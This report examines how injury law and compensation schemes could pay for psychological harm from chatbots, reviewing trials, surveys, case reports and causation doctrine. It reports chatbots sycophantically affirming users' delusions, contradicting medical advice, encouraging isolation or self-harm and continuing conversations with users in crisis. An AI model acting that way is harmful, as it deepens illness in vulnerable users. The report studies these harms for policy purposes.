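# Compensation schemes for psychological harm caused by conversational AI

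## Chatbot harm and the ways law pays for injury

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that holds open-ended conversation with a person. Some chatbots are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Others are companions, built for an ongoing relationship with one user. Since about 2024, users and bereaved families, most of them in the United States, have said that conversations with chatbots drove someone into delusion, dependence, self-harm or suicide, and they want the companies to pay. Courts have long found psychological injury harder to deal with than a broken leg, because it has many causes and doesn't show up on an X-ray. Chatbot cases are harder still, because the injury builds up over weeks of conversation that the user chose to continue, and the user was often unwell or lonely at the start.

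Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, found that it is unclear who is legally responsible for chatbot harm in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union. Possible ways to compensate people include lawsuits, insurance funds and public schemes like those for injured workers and vaccine recipients. These differ greatly in whom they pay and what they cost.

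### The injuries

The gravest claims concern suicide and self-harm. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and the companion chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths by encouraging the person or by continuing the conversation when a human listener would have fetched help. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes a British poll of 2,000 adults, conducted by the charity Mental Health UK in late 2025, in which 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of those users, 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide, while 20% said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. These figures rely on users' own judgements about the chatbots' effects.

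The harms also include delusions, which are false beliefs that evidence does not shift, and mania, a spell of abnormally high mood and energy, usually with little sleep and sometimes with delusions. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a survey of the problem published in August by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), describes users who take a chatbot's fabrications for objective truth and drift away from the people around them. It links this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with whatever the user believes. Such agreement may do harm when it continues over several hundred messages about a user's belief in a secret mission.

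Peart and colleagues report OpenAI's estimate that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users (700 per million) show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (1,500 per million) have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. JCOTS cites a *New York Times* tally of just over 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbots in about a year. Neither number measures how many injuries chatbots caused, because OpenAI's estimate includes people who were already in crisis when they opened the app, and the newspaper could count only the cases its reporters heard about.

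Emotional dependence is harder to measure. JCOTS describes deep and sometimes obsessive attachment, and withdrawal from other people as the chatbot takes their place. There is little survey evidence. *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI* (Gallagher, 2026) summarises an American survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Of those who use AI, 20% said they would find it hard to go without, as did 42% of those who use it daily. These figures include children who rely on AI for homework, so they are at best a loose upper bound on emotional dependence in this group.

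One unusual injury is distress when a companion chatbot changes or disappears. A software update can alter its persona overnight, or the company can shut the product down, which *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls "product sunsetting". The paper also cites users of the companion app Replika who describe guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account, made worse when the companion's replies express hurt or fear. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

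In 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors as a safety measure, and some of them presumably grieved the loss of their chatbot companions. A rule that compensated this grief would charge a company for making its product safer. That is a reason to treat the loss of a companion separately from the other injuries, whatever one thinks of the grief itself.

Smakman notes that under European product liability rules, a claimant without physical injury or property damage must show a medically recognised psychological illness. Delusions that led to a hospital admission would probably meet that standard, but loneliness or sorrow over a chatbot's changed persona usually would not.

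### Companions, assistants and how many people use them

JCOTS defines a companion chatbot as one designed and marketed to offer emotional support or social interaction, and a general-purpose chatbot as one for a broad range of tasks. It concludes that this distinction is of little use for policy because people routinely use general assistants as companions. Usage figures support this conclusion. In Elon University's survey, 83% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. JCOTS also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

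In one study that JCOTS summarises, researchers tested how chatbots respond to adolescent mental health emergencies. General assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time. The risk per user may well be higher on companion products, even though most users, and perhaps most injuries, are on other products.

Any compensation fund or statute has to define which products it covers, and two Virginia bills did this very differently. The House bill covered chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up personal dialogue. The Senate bill covered nearly any open-ended chatbot whose operator had at least 500,000 monthly users worldwide. A fund with a definition like the House bill's could turn away someone who fell ill after months of confiding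 in a general assistant. Knox and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, regardless of what its designer intended. That seems a better starting point for deciding who may claim, but it is a poor basis for a levy because no company knows in advance which users will use its product for companionship.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily, and 4% use them almost constantly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In the same survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4%, or around ten million people, used them for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

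Other surveys produced very different figures, mostly because they asked different questions. Elon University classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", while Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* reported that 6% of adults had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Elon University counted anyone who had used a chatbot for any of seven purposes, most commonly entertainment. Only 20% of its companion users had turned to a chatbot because they felt lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%. Some 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, or about 10% of adult internet users, which is fairly close to Verasight's 6% half a year earlier. A reasonable estimate is that between 4% and 10% of American adults use chatbots in the way that gives rise to these claims.

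Young people use chatbots this way more often. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. Most chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one.

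### Dana

A fictional case makes the payment rules easier to compare. Dana is 24. About one in five American adults under 30 say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). She has a history of bipolar disorder, an illness that causes episodes of depression and mania. She talks with a chatbot for hours each night for ten weeks, then goes into hospital with delusions.

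Her treatment costs $60,000 and she loses $40,000 in wages. Her suffering has no market price, but if we value it at $50,000, the total is $150,000.

Dana's history makes her case difficult. People with bipolar disorder have manic episodes without using a chatbot, and staying up half the night in excited conversation can be an early symptom of an episode as easily as a cause. Her claim is neither frivolous nor clearly valid, and many real claims are likely to resemble it.

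### Routes to payment

Negligence is the ordinary form of fault-based liability, in which an injured person is compensated only after showing that the company was careless. According to Smakman, a chatbot user would have to prove that he suffered harm, that the company should have taken additional precautions, and that its failure to take them caused the harm. For Dana, the precaution might be a system that stops going along with the user when their messages turn delusional. She would then have to show that such a system would have kept her out of hospital. Courts can judge an aircraft maker's care against decades of industry practice, but they have no comparable record for chatbot companies.

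Under strict product liability, the maker pays if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the company took every care. In theory, Dana does not have to prove anything about the company's conduct. In practice, disputes over defective design tend to depend on whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost, which brings back much of the argument about precautions. A court would also first have to decide whether software counts as a product. Whichever legal theory Dana chooses, she must still prove causation.

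Private insurance can cover either the company or Dana. A company's liability insurance pays what the company legally owes. Dana's burden of proof stays the same, because the insurer owes money only if the company does, but there is more likely to be money to collect. If Dana has health insurance, it would pay most of the $60,000 whether or not a chatbot was involved, and disability cover, if she has any, would replace part of her wages. Ordinary health and disability policies pay nothing for suffering. If Dana later wins a lawsuit, her health insurer may be entitled to take back what it spent.

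A no-fault pool is a common fund that many companies pay into and that compensates a defined injury regardless of whether anyone was to blame. The companies might set one up by contract, or a regulator might require it. Dana would apply to an administrator and would not need to show that the chatbot was badly designed. The pool would still need some way to distinguish people whom a chatbot made ill from people who fell ill while using one. Otherwise it would become general health insurance funded by chatbot companies.

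A statutory scheme is a compensation programme that a legislature creates, with its own eligibility rules, tribunal or agency, payment scale and funding, which may be held in a pool. Because the scheme has legal force, it can make every company contribute. It can also replace proof of causation with a presumption, a rule that treats causation as proved unless the other side disproves it. In return for compensation, it can take away the right to sue, a bargain that lawyers call exclusive remedy. Under workers' compensation, for example, an employee hurt at work collects a limited sum without proving fault and, in most cases, cannot sue the employer for more.

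### Four tests

The obvious way to judge these routes is by who gets paid. Under any rule, some people whom a chatbot injured will be refused, and some who would have fallen ill anyway will be paid. Requiring strong proof reduces mistaken payments but increases mistaken refusals. The comparison should also include people who never claim. Someone who is still unwell, or ashamed of what they believed, may not file anything, and a route that needs a determined claimant and a willing lawyer will miss them.

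Speed is the time from filing a claim to receiving money. Dana faces hospital bills and lost wages within months, so a larger sum several years later is worth less to her than it looks, particularly if she has borrowed money or gone without treatment in the meantime.

Overhead is the share of the money spent on a claim that does not reach the injured person. Suppose a company and its insurer spend $250,000 on Dana's claim, including their own lawyers and experts, and she takes home $125,000 after paying hers. The overhead is 50%. Low overhead does not by itself make a process good, since a fund could get its overhead close to zero by paying everyone who applied.

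The remaining test is whether the rule pushes companies to make safer products. Suppose a safeguard would prevent one injury of Dana's size for every 100,000 users. It would prevent $150,000 of loss, or $1.50 per user, so it is worth building if it costs less than $1.50 per user. But a company that expects to pay for only one in ten such injuries would save 15 cents per user, so on cost alone it would not build a safeguard costing 50 cents per user. A pool can weaken the incentive further. If every member pays the same flat fee, a company that builds the safeguard saves almost nothing, because all the members share the savings. The usual remedy is experience rating, which bases each company's contribution on its own claims record.

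This test is useful only if some chatbots are safer than others, and Peart and colleagues have evidence that some are. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user drops five cues of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse into an everyday conversation of 21 turns. The support workers also set the standard for an adequate response. When the cues came gradually, as they probably would from someone like Dana, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 3% to 6% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 59% to 87%. The conversations were scripted, and a better reply doesn't necessarily prevent illness. Still, such a wide gap between products on sale at the same time suggests that companies have a good deal of room to improve.

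## Does chatbot use cause psychological harm?

Making chatbots safer prevents psychological injuries only if chatbots cause some of them. In court, Dana would have to show both general causation, meaning that chatbot use can cause her kind of injury, and specific causation, meaning that it caused hers. A no-fault scheme could presume specific causation, but its designers would still have to settle general causation before deciding which injuries to cover.

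Trials show that chatbots can change how lonely and how attached people feel, usually by small amounts. The evidence on delusions, mania and suicide is mostly individual cases, which make a causal link plausible but can't show how often chatbots cause these harms.

### Randomised trials

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at the MIT Media Lab. They randomly assigned each person to type or to speak with a chatbot that had a neutral or expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Because assignment was random, a clear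 difference between the groups at the end would probably be an effect of the assigned mode or topic.

After adjustment for time spent, people who used voice ended the month slightly less lonely than people who typed (regression coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a loneliness scale of 1 to 4). Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones (0.03), but slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

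In Fang and colleagues' month-long trial, people who talked to a chatbot longer each day finished lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people. This finding matters most for injury claims, but it is also the weakest because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have talked more because of it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these changes.

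*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger trials with 3,534 British adults in total. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 people each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the second trial, the other 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

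The warm versions made people more attached than the cold versions did. Sadness when conversations ended and the wish for future AI companionship were both about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being, the estimated difference between the versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from −0.05 to 0.05. A shift of 0.05 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

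Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more and more while liking it less and less, which resembles the early course of an addiction. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. One more person fitted it for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the topics were also emotional. The second figure implies that the pattern was roughly 1.5 times as common in the more exposed group. This relative risk is probably the closest these trials come to the number needed for an injury claim. But the comparison group also used a chatbot, and nobody diagnosed the participants with anything.

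Kirk and colleagues' trial, which compared warm and cold versions of a chatbot, is most useful for judging design. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a person's life with two alternatives, life without the AI companion and life with a more responsibly designed one. The trial helps with the second comparison, which is close to what a court asks when it decides whether a product was defective. The trial provides little evidence about whether the user would have been better off with no chatbot.

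Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested sycophancy, a design choice that features in many of the complaints. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a control group with no AI. In the main comparison, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social contacts than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations, so the trial may understate the effect of a product that remembers its users. In a separate experiment with 500 people, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones,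 mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Companies that offer the chatbot users prefer may therefore slightly reduce those users' satisfaction with their social contacts.

The newest of these trials, published in November 2026 as *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues), blocked 625 ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day, and the gap was 0.16 two weeks after the experiment ended. People in the 14-day group also met more people in person. Their mood and broader well-being did not change.

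This study is better evidence about chatbot use in general, because it compared having a chatbot with not having one and its participants were established users. Most of them used ChatGPT for work and practical tasks, so the loneliness probably came from asking the chatbot things they would otherwise have asked a colleague or a relative. However, about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, against 14% of the 14-day group, and statistical adjustments can't fully correct for that. Participants also knew which group they were in. Finally, the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

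Some experiments find benefits. De Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion app ended with better emotional and general well-being than those who were not. In another trial, however, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, university students who exchanged messages with a random fellow student became less lonely than those who talked to a supportive chatbot, which did no better than a journal.

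These results are more compatible with Zhao and colleagues' findings than they seem. A chatbot conversation can cheer someone up for an evening but replace a phone call that would have done them more good over the month. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the four weeks and left no lasting improvement.

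These trials reveal little about psychosis or suicide, partly because participants spent little time with the chatbots. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole month, which Dana could spend talking in one night. Even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. Kirk and colleagues also monitored their participants' welfare throughout, as any ethical trial must, and would have intervened if someone had started to become delusional.

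Rare injuries may also not show up in an average. Suppose a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by two standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else. The average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial was 25 times as large. But if the chatbot had hundreds of millions of users, it would harm hundreds of thousands of people. A trial that finds no average effect on depression is therefore good evidence against widespread harm but almost no evidence against the injuries that families describe in their lawsuits.

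### Surveys and cohorts

Surveys can reach people who use chatbots heavily and by choice. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among those who used it intensively or confided a great deal. Across all purposes combined, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

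The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether chatbot use or low well-being came first. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the chatbot for companionship, and they tend to have lower well-being anyway. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect, distress, leads people to the supposed cause, chatbot use. It is a serious problem for nearly all the evidence outside the trials, because chatbots are free, private and available at any hour, which makes them attractive to people in distress.

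Waiting lists also make it hard to tell whether chatbots cause harm. In the Mental Health UK poll that Peart and colleagues describe, 24% of people who used chatbots for their mental health cited long waits for other support. In a separate survey of more than 14,000 users of community mental health services in England, 42% said their mental health got worse while they waited for care. People on waiting lists are therefore more likely both to use a chatbot and to deteriorate, so a researcher who compared users with non-users might blame the chatbot for the deterioration. A simple count of complaints would also mislead, because 66% of the chatbot users in the Mental Health UK poll found chatbots beneficial.

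Cohort studies, which follow the same people over time, can at least establish the order of events. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. The influence seemed to run in both directions. When people turned to chatbots for company more than before, they reported more emotional isolation four months later on a single-question measure. When they felt less connected to others, they later turned to chatbots more. But chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

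*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. Use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being at the end, but there were weak indirect links of about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. People who used the chatbot intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who did had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The same survey measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being, so reverse causation could also explain the links between them. For example, a person who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more.

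Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Many had left the recruitment website, but the heaviest users at the start were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. If the heaviest users were also the most likely to be harmed, the study would have missed much of that harm. The team adjusted statistically for the differences it observed, but this could not recover the outcomes of people who left.

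### Clinical cases

Doctors have described patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appears to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Doctors diagnosed a substance-induced psychosis, so the chatbot was at most a contributor.

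*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic drug, he had improved only a little. By then he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot, whereas before he had spent a few hours on games and social media. His delusions seem to have come first, so the chatbot probably didn't start the illness, but it may have hindered his recovery.

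In both cases, the chatbot plausibly worsened or prolonged an illness that something else had caused. A compensation rule that paid only when a chatbot started an illness would exclude both men. A rule that paid for any worsening would require an estimate of how the illness would have progressed without the chatbot, which doctors find difficult even for patients they have treated for years.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that draws on cases like these, proposes a "delusional feedback loop", in which a person mentions a strange belief, the chatbot agrees, and the person comes back with a more elaborate version. This is plausible because chatbots are often sycophantic and delusions often weaken when other people question them. It is still a hypothesis, and a collection of cases can't show how often harm happens this way.

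Doctors tend to publish the striking cases, and their reports have no comparison group. About half of American adults use chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, roughly half of the people who became psychotic this year would be chatbot users, and some of them would have delusions about chatbots, as earlier patients had delusions about radio and television.

Electronic health records could provide better evidence than single cases because they cover whole populations of patients. A researcher could search the notes of thousands of psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and count how often a clinician suspected harm. That count would not give a rate of harm, because clinicians write down chatbot use when they think to ask about it, and they are more likely to ask when a patient's delusions involve a chatbot. Patients whose notes don't mention chatbots may use them every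 day, so the records would not reliably identify non-users for comparison.

### OpenAI's weekly figures

The weekly estimates for psychosis and suicidal planning that Peart and colleagues quoted in 2026 come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The post also estimated emotional attachment and gave the share of messages showing each sign.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
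|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The categories overlap, so adding them up would double-count some cases. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the first two user figures into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

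These large numbers measure how common distress is among ChatGPT users, not how much of it ChatGPT causes. If 0.07% of comparable adults who never use a chatbot showed the same signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, ChatGPT might have caused none of the 560,000 cases. If the figure for non-users were 0.035%, ChatGPT users would be twice as likely to show the signs, but some or all of the difference could still come from people in crisis seeking out a chatbot. OpenAI did not publish a figure for non-users, and it could hardly have measured one from its own chat logs.

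OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false alarms, and these can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. If 200 of a million users were psychotic or manic, a system that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would flag 180 real cases and about 500 mistaken ones, or about 0.07% of all users. OpenAI gave no error rate, so the true share could be well below the estimate. It could also be higher, because some people in serious trouble never say anything the system would recognise.

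OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But the category covers "potentially heightened" attachment, and the figure doesn't show whether the attachment hurt anyone.

### The missing relative risk

The most useful number for a claimant would be a relative risk for a diagnosed illness, such as how many times more often mania begins among heavy chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. Courts look for this kind of figure when they decide whether an exposure probably caused one person's illness. The trials and cohorts by Fang, Kirk, Ibrahim, Zhao, Zhang, Folk and their colleagues give no such figure for psychosis, mania or suicide. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that there is relatively little research on the causal effect of chatbot use on mental health.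 JCOTS found little evidence so far to support population-wide causal claims about design features and emotional harm, though it saw growing evidence of correlation.

The main obstacle is that a study would have to be very large. If about three in 10,000 young adults develop a first psychosis each year, there would be about one case in every 44 four-week trials the size of Fang and colleagues'. To detect a doubling of the risk with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to follow about 78,000 users and 78,000 comparable non-users for a year. If only heavy users like Dana are at risk, all 78,000 users would have to be heavy users.

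Non-users are also getting harder to find. They tend to be older than users and may differ from them in health, work and social life. Researchers can adjust for age but not for every other difference. Comparing heavy users with light users avoids some of this problem but makes reverse causation a bigger concern, because heavy use may itself be a symptom, as it might be in Dana's case.

Chatbots also change faster than researchers can study them. On one of OpenAI's own tests, which used difficult mental health conversations, the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 met the company's standards 27% of the time, and the version it described in October met them 92% of the time. A better score doesn't prove that fewer people fell ill, but if the improvement was real, a study of people who used ChatGPT that summer would be a poor guide to the risk by Christmas. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues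 could not tell whether Character.AI had changed its models or moderation during their year-long study. Some changes may also be for the worse. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour was rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Research on chatbots lags behind the products, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on scientific findings to decide who gets paid. Someone who falls ill in 2026 may have to rely on research into an earlier version that had already been replaced, while good research on the 2026 version may not appear until 2028 or later. If a scheme required a reliable estimate of relative risk, it would reject nearly everyone in the meantime, including people whom a chatbot had injured.

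The data for a much better study may already exist. Chatbot companies have records of how long each person talked, at what hours and with which version of the model, and hospitals and insurers have records of who received a diagnosis and when. If patients consented to linking these records, researchers could compare people before and after their use increased, and compare users of different versions in the same month. Companies have little reason to volunteer their data, since the results could be used as evidence against them. JCOTS recommends that legislation require more transparency from chatbot companies, partly so that independent researchers can gather evidence.

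## Proving that a chatbot injured a particular person

No published study gives a relative risk for mania among heavy chatbot users, so Dana's lawyers would have to build most of their case from her own history. Courts have long decided disputes about what caused an injury, mostly over fires, car crashes and, later, drugs and chemicals. Their tests also apply to chatbots, though some work poorly when the alleged cause is a conversation that the injured person kept returning to.

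### But-for causes and substantial factors

Under the but-for test, a company caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the company's conduct. In a civil case, Dana only has to convince the jury that this is more likely than not, which lawyers usually read as a probability above 50%.

In a negligence or defect claim, the jury considers whether the person would still have been injured without the careless act or the defect, with the rest of the product unchanged. A claimant therefore loses if a more sceptical chatbot would have left her just as ill, for example because her illness came from sleeping three hours a night. She loses even if she would have been fine with no chatbot at all.

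Many complaints describe a chain of causes, and the family has to prove every link. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, summarises a suit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, that isolation made him dependent on it, and that dependency led to severe depression. If a jury thinks each of those three links is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the probability of all three is about 51%. The parents would also have to prove that the depression led to his death.

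The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to cause the harm on its own. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, gives the standard example of two separate fires that burn down a house together. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly to stop both fire-starters from escaping liability.

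California, where many of the families have sued, uses this test more widely. Its standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it does not have to be the only cause. This helps claimants whose illness had several causes, such as lost sleep, a missed prescription and a chatbot. But judges usually add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so most Californian claimants must also pass the but-for test.

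### Foreseeable harm and the old rule on suicide

A careless company is liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable company could have foreseen. If Dana trips over her charging cable while talking to the chatbot, the conversation may be a but-for cause of her broken wrist, but no court would make the company pay. It gets easier each year to show that delusions were foreseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, so it could hardly call a case from 2026 unforeseeable.

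Suicide long had a special rule. American courts traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation, so a family could not recover from someone whose carelessness had contributed to the death. They made exceptions:

- The defendant's wrong caused a mental illness so severe that the person could not understand or control what they were doing.
- The defendant had custody of the person or was treating them, as a psychiatric hospital does, and so had a duty to prevent suicide.
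- The defendant meant to cause serious distress. A Californian appeal court allowed such a claim in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), provided that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

Some courts now drop the special rule for suicide and ask only whether the death was foreseeable. This test suits the families best because the rule's exceptions fit chatbots poorly. To use the mental illness exception, families would have to prove that the chatbot caused a severe illness, which the medical evidence barely supports so far. The intent exception requires proof of what people at the company intended, and even a reckless product launch doesn't meet that standard.

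*Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) makes the custody exception harder to apply to chatbots. California's Supreme Court held in that case that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A chatbot company could argue that its product is at most a counsellor of this kind. The families can fairly reply that a manufacturer owes its customers a duty even without a special relationship. The Shamblins also allege that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed therapist, which would make its role more like a hospital's than a church's.

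### Illness that was already there

Dana's bipolar disorder does not defeat her claim. Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant is liable for the full harm a careless act causes, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. If the act would have upset most people for an evening but put Dana in hospital, the defendant must pay for her hospital care.

The rule applies to mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz Corp.* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was not physically injured in a car crash but began behaving strangely within minutes, and doctors later diagnosed schizophrenia. A federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether the crash had triggered an illness she was already prone to. However, when the only injury is emotional, some courts first require that the conduct would have seriously distressed an ordinary person. A claimant can sometimes answer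 that the defendant knew about the vulnerability, and Dana may well have told the chatbot about her diagnosis in the first week.

An existing illness can still reduce what the defendant pays. The court in *Steinhauser* also accepted that a jury should discount the award for any harm the girl would have suffered without the crash. Similarly, Green and colleagues say that a defendant who brings on chronic back pain that would have arrived later anyway owes less than one who causes a lifetime of it. When a defendant worsens an illness, it owes only for the worsening, though in some states it pays for all the harm if the jury cannot separate the worsening from the existing illness.

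In a lawsuit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into intense delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He does not have to claim that ChatGPT caused his bipolar disorder, but he will need a doctor to say how that episode would have gone without it.

### From relative risk to one person's illness

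For injuries such as cancer, where nobody can see the cause at work in one patient, courts often borrow from group studies. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 comparable non-users develop mania in a year, and that researchers have shown that heavy chatbot use raises the number. The share of the heavy users' cases that the chatbot caused is the number of extra cases divided by all cases. With RR for the relative risk, that is:

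Probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Cases per 10,000 non-users | Cases per 10,000 heavy users | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 67% |

If a jury knows only that a claimant is one of the 15 heavy users who fell ill, the best estimate of the probability that the chatbot caused her illness is one third, and she loses. With group data as her only evidence, she needs a relative risk above 2, because at exactly 2 the probability is 50%, which is not more likely than not.

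The rule is harsh for relative risks near 2, because a small difference decides whether the company pays for every case or none. At a relative risk of 1.9, the chatbot caused 47% of the cases and the company pays for none of them, while at 2.1 it caused 52% and the company pays for all of them. Green and colleagues note that some judges and scholars would rather pay each claimant in proportion to the probability of causation, but that courts had not adopted this approach for toxic substances.

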